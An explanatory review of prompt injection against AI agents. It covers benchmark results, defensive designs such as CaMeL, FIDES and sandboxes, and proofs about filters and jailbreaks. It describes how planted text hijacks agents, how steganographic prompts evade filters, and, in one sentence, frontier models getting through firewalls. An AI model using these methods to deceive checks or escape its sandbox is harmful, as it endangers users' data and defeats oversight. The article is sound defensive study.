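One safeguard can also undermine another. A separate classifier, meant to stop people from using Fable 5.1 for hacking, passes some requests to Opus 4.8, an older model that is easier to inject. In the September test with the earlier version of Shade, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, and 9.26% of all attacks succeeded. No attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The success rate against Opus 5 was 2.68%, up from 0.56% in July, apparently because Opus 4.8 was now answering 57% of its requests. Anthropic says it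 is working on how its classifiers interact.

### Results on the Gray Swan benchmark

Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark allows some comparison between companies' models. The firm built it with the UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several model developers. It replays attacks from public competitions, and Gray Swan favoured those that worked on several models. The attacks are designed to make an agent do something irreversible, such as leaking private data, deleting files or sending money. The table shows the probability that at least one of 15 attempts on a scenario succeeds.

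Gray Swan enlarged the benchmark between July and September, so only figures in the same column are comparable. The first two columns of figures come from Anthropic's system cards, except the July figure for Fable 5, which comes from The Decoder's caption to Anthropic's chart. The last column comes from OpenAI.

| Model | July 2026 (28 scenarios, 1,130 attacks) | September 2026 (37 scenarios, 1,804 attacks) | OpenAI's figures, September 2026 (1,810 attacks) |
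|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | – | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | 6.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0% | – |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | – | 9.2% | – |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | – | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | – | – |
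| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 8.5% |

In each column, the rate fell sharply between one model and its successor, from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, from 6.5% for Fable 5 to 1.0% for Fable 5.1, and from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Comparisons across columns are misleading because the test changed. Opus 5's rate more than doubled between July and September because the later test had more scenarios and attacks, and older models answered some of the requests sent to Opus 5.

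The comparison between companies is rougher. The Claude models ran without their extra safeguards against injection, while Anthropic says that rival models ran through public endpoints, which may include safeguards. If they do, the rival models would presumably do worse without them, so this difference doesn't account for Anthropic's lead. Astra's 8.5% and Fable 5.1's 1.0% also aren't directly comparable, because the two sets of attacks are nearly the same size but not identical, and OpenAI's figure is for a version of Astra with its safeguards on. Fable 5.1 was probably ahead, but it is unclear by how much.

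Other tests show less steady progress. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Anthropic's browser test, run without safeguards, succeeded 50.7% of the time against Sonnet 4.6, 5.9% against Mythos Preview and 31.5% against Opus 4.8. In July, Anthropic reported success rates of 29.7% for Mythos 5, 3.70% for Opus 5 and 0.93% for Sonnet 5. Mythos 5 was much easier to hijack than the earlier Mythos Preview, and the more capable models were not always the most resistant.

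Attack success also depends on the agent's task. In February, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 always failed in a restricted coding environment, but 17.8% of single attempts succeeded when the model was controlling a computer through its screen, VentureBeat reported. On the September benchmark, Fable 5.1 was still most vulnerable when controlling a screen. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 4.1% of those scenarios, compared with 0.3% for coding and none for other tool use.

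OpenAI publishes more about injection than it did a year ago. In December 2025, it tested GPT-5.2 against known attacks. VentureBeat criticised the company for doing the same with GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and for covering only connectors, which link the model to other services. OpenAI has since dropped that test because recent models nearly always pass it.

Both companies have released newer models since September. OpenAI's other GPT-6 models seem to resist injection less well than Astra. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites figures from a blog's analysis of OpenAI's system card. They imply that 2.87% of indirect attacks succeed against GPT-6 Sol and 4.20% against GPT-6 Luna. If these figures are right and OpenAI did not change its test, GPT-6 Luna is slightly easier to hijack than GPT-5.6 Luna, for which TechRepublic reports a 2.94% attack success rate.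 OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also lists a later addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and the contents list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows that its system card again has a section on prompt injection.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic claim

Anthropic's staff have made bolder claims in conversation than the company makes in writing. In July 2026, Cat Wu told Willison at a conference that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". She added that the main risks, including prompt injection and data theft, were far lower than with an average human reviewer. But in its August article on auto mode, Anthropic acknowledged that its classifiers do not eliminate the risk. In September, the company reported that the stronger version of Shade found a successful attack for nearly every coding scenario.

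Anthropic's written position is therefore close to OpenAI's, since both companies expect some attacks to succeed and rely on several defences to make this rare. Wu may have meant every attack Anthropic knew of in Claude Code, which would fit that position. OpenAI was writing seven months earlier about a browser agent that might open any web page, and it still advised users to keep the agent logged out of their accounts where possible and avoid giving it very broad tasks.

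The sceptics have softened their position a little. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) responded to the July benchmark results by repeating that prevention is impossible in general, but added that "we are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases". He now asserts claim (1) without claim (2), whereas a year earlier he had come closest of these writers to claim (3). Willison would "love to believe" that Anthropic has solved the problem for Claude Code users, but wants more independent confirmation.

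### Whether the models have only learned the tests

Outside confirmation matters partly because developers train against the kinds of attack they test. GPT-Red supplies attacks for both OpenAI's training and its tests, so Astra's 0.21% might show only that the model has learned to resist GPT-Red's attacks. For jailbreaks, OpenAI guards against this by taking half of its fixed test prompts from an attacker it kept out of training, but it describes no such split for injection.

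The results for the three GPT-5.6 models give this objection some support, because OpenAI's tests and Gray Swan's rank the models in opposite orders. On OpenAI's tests, TechRepublic reports, 2.94% of indirect attacks succeeded against Luna, 3.32% against Terra and 3.77% against Sol. On the July version of Gray Swan's benchmark, Sol did best at 20.0% and Luna did by far the worst at 43.9%. The differences on OpenAI's tests are small and may mean little. But if those tests cannot detect a gap as large as the one Gray Swan found, they are a poor guide to how a model will cope with other attackers.

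Astra also improved against attacks from other sources, and its attack success rate on Gray Swan's benchmark was less than a third of Sol's. In another test, which OpenAI designed to study communication between agents, the models had a browsing task and could reach a simulated message board. The board contained harmful instructions, such as to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol followed them in 52% of runs and Astra in none. Astra's resistance therefore seems to extend beyond GPT-Red's attacks, though it is probably weaker against others. The attack success rate fell by a factor of about 18 on OpenAI's own tests and about 3 on Gray Swan's, although OpenAI's rate counts single attempts and Gray Swan's counts sets of 15.

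Anthropic answers the objection by testing on held-out material. It keeps the environments of its browser test out of training, and it had not seen the 72 scenarios that Trajectory Labs used. A model therefore cannot do well by memorising the test, but a new scenario can still contain a familiar kind of attack.

The two versions of Shade show that an attack's success rate can depend heavily on the attacker. In Anthropic's September tests, which used the same 40 scenarios for both, the earlier version succeeded on 2.68% of its attempts against Opus 5 and the stronger one on 90.93%. Anthropic considers the stronger version a useful stress test but much harsher than reality, because Gray Swan trained it on those scenarios and it had 200 attempts at each. That is reasonable, since real attackers usually don't know the details of their target's set-up and may be detected if they try repeatedly.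 But the earlier version's low success rate clearly can't be assumed to hold for other attackers.

Fable 5.1 may have done much better. Even the stronger attacker failed on all 2,826 requests that the model answered itself. However, the hacking classifier had sent about 64% of requests to Opus 4.8 instead, and the attacks left for Fable 5.1 may have been easier to resist.

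## The case that security has to come from the system around the model

Some security researchers prefer not to rely on attack success rates at all, because the rates depend heavily on the attacker and the next attacker may be better than any the developer has tested against. They assume that somebody will fool the model and try to design the surrounding software so that a fooled model can do little harm.

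If this works for some useful tasks, claim (3) is false even if every model remains vulnerable to injection. The invoice finder described earlier suggests that it does, but that system has only one job. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, presents CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that extends the idea to assistants with a set of tools.

### One request under CaMeL

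CaMeL builds on Willison's proposal in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). In that design, a privileged model plans the work and calls the tools but never reads untrusted text. That text goes to a quarantined model, which has no tools and stores its results under placeholder names. The privileged model can use those names to have a summary shown to the user without reading it.

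Debenedetti and colleagues found a gap in this pattern. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, and text planted in the notes could make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant would then send the document to the attacker while following its plan exactly.

CaMeL closes the gap by tracking where each value came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, illustrates this with a user who wants to remind Bob about tomorrow's meeting and has Bob's address in the latest email. The work goes as follows:

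1. The privileged model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but nothing from the mailbox. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python, which fetches the last email, gets Bob's address from it and sends a reminder there. The program already contains the reminder's wording.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line and fetches the email. It labels the email as untrusted, because strangers can write to the mailbox.
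3. The second line passes the email to the quarantined model, which must answer in the form of an email address. The interpreter records that the address came from the email, so the address counts as untrusted too.
4. Before running the last line, the interpreter checks a policy. This policy always permits fetching mail, but it permits sending only to trusted recipients. If the user's settings list the address as a known one, the reminder goes out. If not, the interpreter can ask the user to approve it.

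If the email contains a planted instruction to delete the mailbox, the instruction has no effect, because the program has no deletion step and the only model that reads the email has no tools. If the planted text instead makes the quarantined model return a stranger's address, the policy check stops the program. Both protections work even if no model notices the attack.

### What CaMeL guarantees

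The privileged model writes a program based only on the user's request. Whatever a stranger emails the user, the agent's tool calls will follow one of the paths through that program, and every call will have passed the policy.

This is a worst-case guarantee, since it covers attacks that nobody has thought of. But it holds only if the request is trustworthy, so a user who pastes an attacker's text into it defeats the design. The labels and the policy also have to be right, and the interpreter has to track every route by which data can travel. Garby and colleagues (2026) point out in *The LLMbda Calculus* that a guarantee based on tracking doesn't cover routes that aren't tracked.

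The guarantee also doesn't cover some harms. Planted text could still get Bob's reminder sent to another of the user's known contacts, because the policy permits that. It could also distort a summary that the user reads, which CaMeL's designers explicitly don't try to prevent. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026), the designers also built two working side channels against their own system. A side channel leaks information through a program's observable behaviour, such as whether it stops with an error, rather than through a labelled value. The CaMeL paper concludes that prompt injection is not yet solved.

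The guarantee also does not carry over to designs that borrow only part of CaMeL. *INFUSE* (2026) reports tests of a simplified version on agents that run shell commands. This version derived permissions from the user's request alone, as CaMeL does, but left out most of the rest of the system, and it produced no clear reduction in attack success. The researchers limit this result to their own adaptation, and it is weak evidence against the full design.

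### The cost in completed tasks

CaMeL's designers tested it on AgentDojo, the standard agent benchmark. In the headline result, which Narisetty and colleagues report for OpenAI's o3 model, an agent using CaMeL solved 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an agent without it. No attack of the kind CaMeL covers succeeded.

The same protection reduced performance more in an older model, GPT-4o. The figures below come from *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025). The researchers measured the undefended agent themselves but used the results CaMeL's designers had reported, because they could not fully reproduce them.

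| Model | Conditions | Tasks solved without CaMeL | Tasks solved with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Under attack | 84% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | No attack | 83.0% | 53.6% |
| GPT-4o | Under attack | 50.0% | 54.5% |

With GPT-4o, CaMeL's task completion rate was nearly 30 percentage points lower than the undefended agent's when there were no attacks. Under attack it was no lower, because the attacks disrupted so much of the undefended agent's work. The attacks succeeded against the undefended agent 57.7% of the time. CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many tokens, so it is slower and more expensive to run.

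The zero in these tests is less impressive because a much simpler defence also achieved it. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a defence in which a second model removes anything suspicious from tool results. With GPT-4o, it reduced attack success on AgentDojo to zero, and the agent solved 74% of tasks when there was no attack. They concluded that the benchmark's attacks are weak. A better attacker could defeat this kind of filter, but the argument for CaMeL rests on how the system is built and doesn't depend on the benchmark.

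People who distrust filters welcomed CaMeL because of that difference. Willison has said that a 99% detection rate is a failing grade in application security, because an attacker's job is to find the other 1%. He called CaMeL the first defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees. Schneier (2025) wrote in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* that it seemed like "an important advance". Four months later he wrote that no agentic system was secure against these attacks, so he evidently did not think CaMeL had solved the problem.

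### Labels without a fixed plan

CaMeL's labels are a form of information-flow control, an old technique in which software labels data and carries the labels over to anything computed from it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that also uses labels but doesn't fix the whole plan in advance.

FIDES labels each piece of data for integrity (whether it is trusted) and for confidentiality (who may read it). Combined data inherits the restrictions of all its sources. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. If either document is untrusted, so is the summary. One policy permits a consequential action only if the decision to take it rests on trusted data, and another permits sending information only to people who may read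 it.

In a simple agent, these policies would stop the work, because one email from a stranger makes the entire conversation untrusted. FIDES therefore puts untrusted results into variables that the planning model can pass on but not read. To send a colleague a summary of three emails, the planner fetches them, has a quarantined model summarise them and sends the variable that holds the summary. If the planner needs information about the hidden text, it can send the quarantined model a yes-or-no question. The answer carries only one bit, and a policy may allow untrusted text that much influence.

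FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo when its policies were enforced. Without enforcement, attacks succeeded against every design that Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES, so hiding the text was not enough on its own. With its policies enforced, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a simple agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1.

The formal guarantee for confidential data, explicit secrecy, rules out direct flows, such as copying a secret into an outgoing message. It does not cover what an observer could infer from the order of the agent's tool calls. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee that would cover such inferences, but it would in effect forbid any outwardly visible tool call after the agent had read something confidential.

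### Taking a capability away

A developer can also limit what the agent can reach without changing how it works. An agent can't be used to steal data if it lacks any one part of the lethal trifecta, which is private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the agent needs human supervision or another reliable check.

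Because the rule counts changing things as well as sending them, it also covers some of the damage that the trifecta misses, such as deleted files. Meta gives three hypothetical agents that follow it:

| Agent | What it can do freely | What the developer restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | Read the web and use the customer's private details | Actions: a person confirms each booking or payment, and web requests go only to addresses from trusted sources |
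| Research browser | Read any page, fill in forms and send requests anywhere | Private data: the browser runs in a sandbox without the user's logged-in sessions |
| Internal coding agent | Reach production systems and change them | Input: a filter admits only material from trusted authors |

A sandbox is an environment in which ordinary software limits the files, programs and network addresses that an agent can reach. Suppose a coding agent runs in a sandbox that contains one project and can contact only the company's own package server. Planted text might still make the agent ruin the project, but it can't make the agent read the user's mail, which isn't in the sandbox, or upload the code to an address the sandbox blocks. Unlike CaMeL, the sandbox lets the agent plan and replan freely within these limits.

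Even when an agent can reach only a list of permitted addresses, data can leave through any of them that accepts uploads from anybody. The sandbox also has to stop the agent from getting around the restrictions. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026, Willison wrote that frontier models had proved astonishingly good at getting through firewalls when they believed their instructions were credible. He responded by putting more effort into running agents without access to harmful tools or data.

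Meta does not treat its rule as sufficient. A user may approve a harmful action without reading the warning, and a misled agent can still give its user false information.

### Computer use and runtime enforcement

CaMeL suits tools with clear meanings, such as one that sends an email to a given recipient. An agent that controls a computer through its screen mostly clicks on coordinates, and the same click might log in or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen. The agent normally looks at the screen before every action, which CaMeL's design prevents its planner from doing.

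In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) nevertheless made the design work for such agents. The team includes two of CaMeL's designers. The planner never sees the screen. It writes a program with a branch for each situation it can predict, such as a cookie notice or a failed click. A quarantined model then uses the screen to identify which situation applies. These programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 tool calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo.

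The researchers say the design retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. That figure is for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 109 tasks, and it counts a task as solved if any of five attempts worked. The agent solved 28% of the tasks on the first attempt. Making five attempts in practice would require a way to identify the successful one.

Planted instructions cannot add actions to these programs, but an attacker can still influence which branch the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues found that this was a real weakness. In one test, an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice sent the agent to another website. They tried checking the screen against the page's code and consulting a second model, but attacks got past both defenses. They also left out CaMeL's data policies because policies for clicks are hard to write.

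Other teams enforce limits while an existing agent runs, which avoids having to rebuild it. Progent checks each tool call against a set of rules. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that builds security tools on this approach, tested it with a small open-weight model. Progent reduced average attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack they wrote to evade it reached only 2.6%. They describe this as one weak attack on one weak model. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *AutoDojo*. They took five defences that had stopped nearly all of a fixed attack set on GPT-4o-mini and tested them against an automated adaptive attacker. Attack success rose against every defence except Progent.

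Enforcement can also happen further down, in the kernel, the core of the operating system that every program must go through to open a file or a network connection. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes software that compares the agent's operations there with what its user asked for. It stops only the operations that don't fit and lets the agent find another way to finish. Across four recent models it blocked 74.1% of attacks on average, from 61.1% on one model to 100% on another, and the agents kept at least 96.8% of their usefulness. Moving a check into ordinary software therefore doesn't produce a worst-case guarantee by itself, because a person or program still has to judge whether an operation fits the request, and here that judgement missed about a quarter of the attacks.

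### Who writes the policies

CaMeL's designers admit that users have to write and maintain its policies, and that frequent requests for approval wear people down until they agree to everything. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking such policies through himself.

Foerster and colleagues doubt that people can write the policies alone. Nobody has a method for deriving policies automatically, and users differ in what they are willing to share. Foerster and colleagues expect that a specially trained model will have to help, which would bring back the risk of error that the policies were supposed to remove. Progent already has a model write its rules. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that Progent became much less useful with larger sets of tools, because accurate rules became hard to assign.

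This objection is weaker inside companies, which already employ people to decide who may do what. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes security teams responsible for keeping agents within permitted bounds, and warns that a valid login does not establish what an agent is authorised to do. A person with a home assistant has no security team and would depend on the vendor's default settings.

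### When the next step depends on untrusted text

The most serious objection is that many ordinary tasks can't be planned without reading text written by strangers. *ARGUS* (2026) calls a task context-dependent if the correct next action depends on material the agent finds while working. Wang, Li and colleagues surveyed 41 defences in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) and judged that 34 could not handle such tasks.

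Li and colleagues counted only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks that require the agent to change its plan along the way, so CaMeL's 77% on that benchmark is weak evidence of how well it would handle work that does. They built a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require such changes. Each task also includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page telling the agent to log in first. CaMeL and other designs that depend on an initial plan lost much of their usefulness on these tasks.

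But some context-dependent tasks are harder for these designs than others. Wang and colleagues divide these tasks into five types. The table applies the types to the mail assistant and shows the expected result for a program written in advance, as in CaMeL.

| Type of task | Example | With a program written in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | The user names the calendar tool for the next step | Planted text can't substitute another tool |
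| Filling in a value | Send the reminder to the address in the email | Possible, but planted text may change the address within the limits of the policy |
| Choosing a branch | Book a room if the supplier confirms Thursday | Possible, but planted text may decide which branch runs |
| Calculating | Accept the lowest of three quotes | Possible, but planted text may corrupt the comparison |
| Following delegated instructions | Do what the supplier's email asks | Impossible, because the steps are in the email |

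In the middle three rows, the agent can do the work, but an attacker may cause a wrong answer without breaking any rule. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences against attacks of all five types, using GPT-4o-mini. Progent and another defence, Melon, stopped nearly all the attacks that switched tools, but did little better than an undefended agent against attacks on values, branches and calculations. The tool calls in those attacks looked legitimate, and these defences check whether a call is permitted, not whether the reasoning behind it is sound. The researchers did not test CaMeL. Its labels would stop a reminder from going to a stranger, but would not show that the assistant had accepted the wrong quote.

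Defenders reply, in part, that the loss is smaller than it seems. Foerster and colleagues argue that a planner can make many apparently context-dependent tasks predictable by preparing enough branches, and that better planning models will do this better. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to groups of agents, makes a similar argument about setup. The planner has to know the format of each tool's output in advance, and standard tool descriptions often leave this out. The researchers had to add it, but they regard this as a modest, one-time job for a developer.

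Better planning can't help when the user delegates instructions to text the agent will read. Foerster and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of keeping the planner away from untrusted text. The usual answer is to ask the user to approve each step, but Narisetty and colleagues object that an attacker can mislead the user as well. They consider the deepest open problem in the area to be which of these tasks anyone can secure. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks by how much the user had specified and found that attacks succeeded far more often on requests that left the choice of action to what the agent read.

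Beurer-Kellner and colleagues intend their designs to stop agents from solving arbitrary tasks, and they consider this a valuable trade-off between usefulness and security. On that view, a user who wants the assistant to do what suppliers ask should first decide which requests to allow. The assistant might answer questions about orders and propose meeting times, but never forward mail or make payments. A supplier could then choose among the allowed actions, and a policy could block everything else. If the user won't set any such limit, the policy has nothing to enforce, because the user has authorised whatever the email says.

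## Whether the impossibility proofs apply to prompt injection

On 31 July 2026, Schneier responded to Anthropic's results for Opus 5 by writing that "we know" that "preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case". The first reader to comment asked "We do?" and objected that the paper behind the claim was about jailbreaks. Schneier and Raghavan had been less certain in a January essay published on Schneier on Security.

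Neither Schneier nor the reader named the paper, but the objection fits most of the proofs cited on this subject. One way to judge such a proof is to consider an assistant that deletes every email unread. It can't be injected through email, so a theorem that every agent is vulnerable would be false. A correct theorem must contain an assumption that excludes this assistant, usually some requirement that the agent be useful, and that assumption tends to show how widely the theorem applies.

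### Bad behaviour that training leaves behind

One of the earliest proofs concerns jailbreaks. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked whether training makes a model safe if it reduces a bad behaviour without removing it completely. They treat the model as a mixture of two parts:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P gives the probability of each text the model might write, P₋ is an ill-behaved part and P₊ a well-behaved one. The number α is the weight of the ill-behaved part before the model has read anything. A function B scores each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The proof needs three assumptions:

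- The weight α is greater than zero, though it may be tiny.
- Whatever the prompt, sentences from P₋ score γ or less on average, where γ is a negative number.
- The two parts write differently. In text drawn from P₋, each new sentence is more probable under P₋ than under P₊, on average by more than β on a logarithmic scale.

The theorem is that for any ε > 0, some prompt of (1/β)(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) sentences brings the model's average score below γ + ε. The model then behaves almost as badly as its ill-behaved part would alone.

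The proof treats the prompt as evidence about which part of the model is producing the text. Each sentence typical of the ill-behaved part, P₋, multiplies the odds of P₋ by roughly e^β. If α is one in a million and β is 5, three sentences multiply the odds by about 3.3 million, which makes P₋ about three times as likely as the other part. Better training makes α smaller, but the required prompt length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. Generating n answers and keeping the best one adds only (log n)/β sentences to that length.

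The proof also shows how to construct such prompts. Wolf and colleagues tried this on Meta's Llama 2 13B, using a copy fine-tuned to behave badly as a stand-in for P₋. The original model began behaving badly after about three sentences, as the theory predicted.

The mathematics doesn't depend on who wrote the prompt, so text in a stranger's email could in principle serve as the adversarial prompt. The scoring function, B, is a bigger obstacle because it scores a sentence by itself, whereas an injected action is wrong because of who asked for it. For example, booking a call on Thursday is wrong if the supplier requested it but the user didn't. The paper doesn't extend the theorem to such cases, which would require fixing the user's request, scoring actions against it, and showing that the three assumptions still hold for text that arrives through a tool.

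The theorem doesn't apply to the assistant that deletes its email, because the text never reaches the model and so can't change the odds. The theorem also covers only the model, and even a model whose output comes entirely from P₋ can't send mail without a mail tool.

### Filters and disguised text

Other proofs concern filters around the model. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) covers filters that judge the meaning of a model's inputs or outputs, with a malicious user as the attacker.

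Glukhov and colleagues' first result applies Rice's theorem, which implies that if a provider allows some program behaviours and forbids others, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour is allowed. Such an algorithm could also be used to determine whether any given program ever stops. One could add forbidden behaviour to the end of the program and run the algorithm on the result. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve this problem, known as the halting problem, for every program. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory.

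Their second result does apply to inputs and outputs of limited length. They assume that the model can apply any reversible transformation the user asks for, such as encryption, and they count a disguised forbidden text as forbidden if the recipient can reverse the disguise. Under these assumptions, an output filter must block either all strings within the length limit or none of them.

Suppose a filter allows one output and forbids another. Some reversible transformation turns the forbidden output into the allowed one, so the allowed output might be an encoding of the forbidden one. Without information about what the user can decode, the filter would have to forbid both.

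This argument applies only if the recipient can decode the disguised text. The user can do so in a jailbreak, but in an injection the user is the victim and doesn't know the encoding. A calendar tool can't decode a disguised booking either, so it won't book the call. Data theft is different, because the attacker receives the message and can decode it. The theorem is therefore a good reason to distrust a filter that searches outgoing mail for secrets. It doesn't apply to a rule about who may receive mail, since disguising the text doesn't change the address.

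Glukhov and colleagues also describe users who request harmless pieces separately and assemble them into something harmful. They note that an agent's tools might do the assembling. Several permitted tool calls could then together produce a harmful result that checking each call separately would miss.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use cryptography to reach a similar conclusion about filters on incoming prompts. Let G be any program that generates sufficiently varied innocent prompts. Their main theorem is that there exist a model M′ and a second generator G′, about as fast as G, such that prompts from G′ can make M′ produce harmful output and no filter that runs much faster than M′ can distinguish them from the prompts of G.

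The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that are quick to create but slow to solve. The one that Ball and colleagues use requires computing

r^(2^t) mod n, where n = p × q

Whoever chose the primes p and q can solve the puzzle quickly, but as far as anyone knows, everyone else has to perform t squarings one after another. G′ encrypts a harmful request with the solution to a puzzle and hides the result in the random choices that a language model makes as it writes, so the text looks ordinary. M′ recovers those choices, solves the puzzle (which the filter doesn't have time to do), decrypts the request and carries it out.

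The filter has to let innocent prompts through, which rules out the assistant that deletes every email. The attacker could well be a third party, since anyone who knows the construction can write such a prompt. But the theorem shows only that some model has this weakness. M′ has it because Ball and colleagues built the decoder into it, and they acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. An ordinary model would presumably need decoding instructions in the planted text, where a filter might find them.

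Ball and colleagues prove related results for filters on outputs, for filters that rewrite prompts, and for attackers who share a secret key with the model. A second reader of Schneier's post made an argument similar to the last result. He said that two parties with shared information can always hide messages from an observer, so no guard on a model's input or output can stop every injection. His point about covert communication is sound, but a stranger who emails somebody's assistant doesn't normally share a secret with it.

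These results are a good reason not to rely on a filter to contain a model from an untrusted developer, but they are much weaker evidence about an agent whose developer trains it to resist injection. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety can't come from filters outside the model, but a sandbox is also outside the model and doesn't have to judge whether text is harmful.

### Two theorems from 2026

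Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, address prompt injection by name. They consider a wrapper D that rewrites each prompt before the model reads it. Let X be the space of possible prompts, and let f(x) measure how far the model's response to prompt x departs from safe behaviour. A prompt is safe if f(x) is below a threshold τ. A developer might want D to have three properties:

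- **Continuity:** similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- **Preserved usefulness:** D(x) = x whenever x is safe.
- **Completeness:** f(D(x)) < τ for every x in X.

Bhatt and colleagues prove that no wrapper has all three properties if f is continuous and X is connected (roughly, all in one piece) and contains both safe and unsafe prompts. They also assume that distinct prompts have separate neighbourhoods, a mild technical condition. They checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematics.

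An example with numbers in place of prompts shows how the proof works. Let X be the numbers from 0 to 1, with f(x) = x and τ = 0.5. D must leave every number below 0.5 unchanged. Continuity then forces it to leave 0.5 unchanged too, and 0.5 isn't safe. But D can send every number x above 0.5 to 1 − x, which is safe. This wrapper fails on a single borderline prompt out of infinitely many. Bhatt and colleagues also prove that a whole region stays unsafe if f rises more steeply at the border than the wrapper can compensate for.

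Real prompts are strings of discrete tokens, so the continuous theorem fits them only loosely. The researchers' theorem for finite sets is much less restrictive. It allows a wrapper to be both complete and useful, as long as the wrapper sometimes turns two different prompts into the same one. A filter that replaces every malicious email with the notice "message removed" does this. The hard part is recognising the malicious emails, which the theorem doesn't address.

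Bhatt and colleagues' own measurements also show how a wrapper can avoid the limit in their continuous theorem. They mapped 82 kinds of prompt for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, and calculated what various wrappers would achieve. A wrapper that could change prompts only slightly would leave 55 kinds unsafe, while a discontinuous one that could change them more would leave none. The researchers say their theorems don't cover training, new architectures, checks on outputs, human review, or systems that may reject an input. The proofs therefore don't apply to adversarial training, auto mode's action classifier or CaMeL.

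Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, come closest to a theorem about injection itself. Abdelnabi also co-wrote the paper that named indirect prompt injection. The two argue that planted text often does harm by being false, whether or not it contains an instruction. Suppose the supplier's email mentions that the user agreed by phone to a call on Thursday. A helpful assistant should perhaps book the call if the claim is true, but the same sentence is an attack if the claim is false.

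In their notation, w⁺ is a state of the world in which an action a is appropriate. In w⁻, the action is inappropriate but an attacker has made it look appropriate. O(w) is everything the agent can observe in state w, including the results of any checks. π(o, a) is the probability that the agent takes action a after observing o. If O(w⁺) = O(w⁻), then

π(O(w⁻), a) + [1 − π(O(w⁺), a)] = 1

The first term is the probability of carrying out the attack, and the second is the probability of blocking the legitimate action. They sum to 1 because the agent observes the same thing in both states and so acts with the same probability p in both, which gives p + (1 − p) = 1. An assistant that books the call 90% of the time when the claim is true also books it 90% of the time when the claim is a lie.

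This theorem is about third parties, and it covers the whole system because π can be any procedure and O includes every check. It even covers the assistant that deletes its email, for which p is 0 and every legitimate booking of this kind fails. But it also applies to a human secretary with the same information. The limit comes from acting on unverified claims and would remain if the agent contained no language model.

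The theorem is also conditional. The paper's abstract says that an attacker "can always construct" a context in which a blocked action looks legitimate. The appendix qualifies this, saying that the theorem doesn't prove that two such states exist in every deployment and that a trustworthy check removes the ambiguity. In the example, the assistant could ask the user whether the phone conversation took place.

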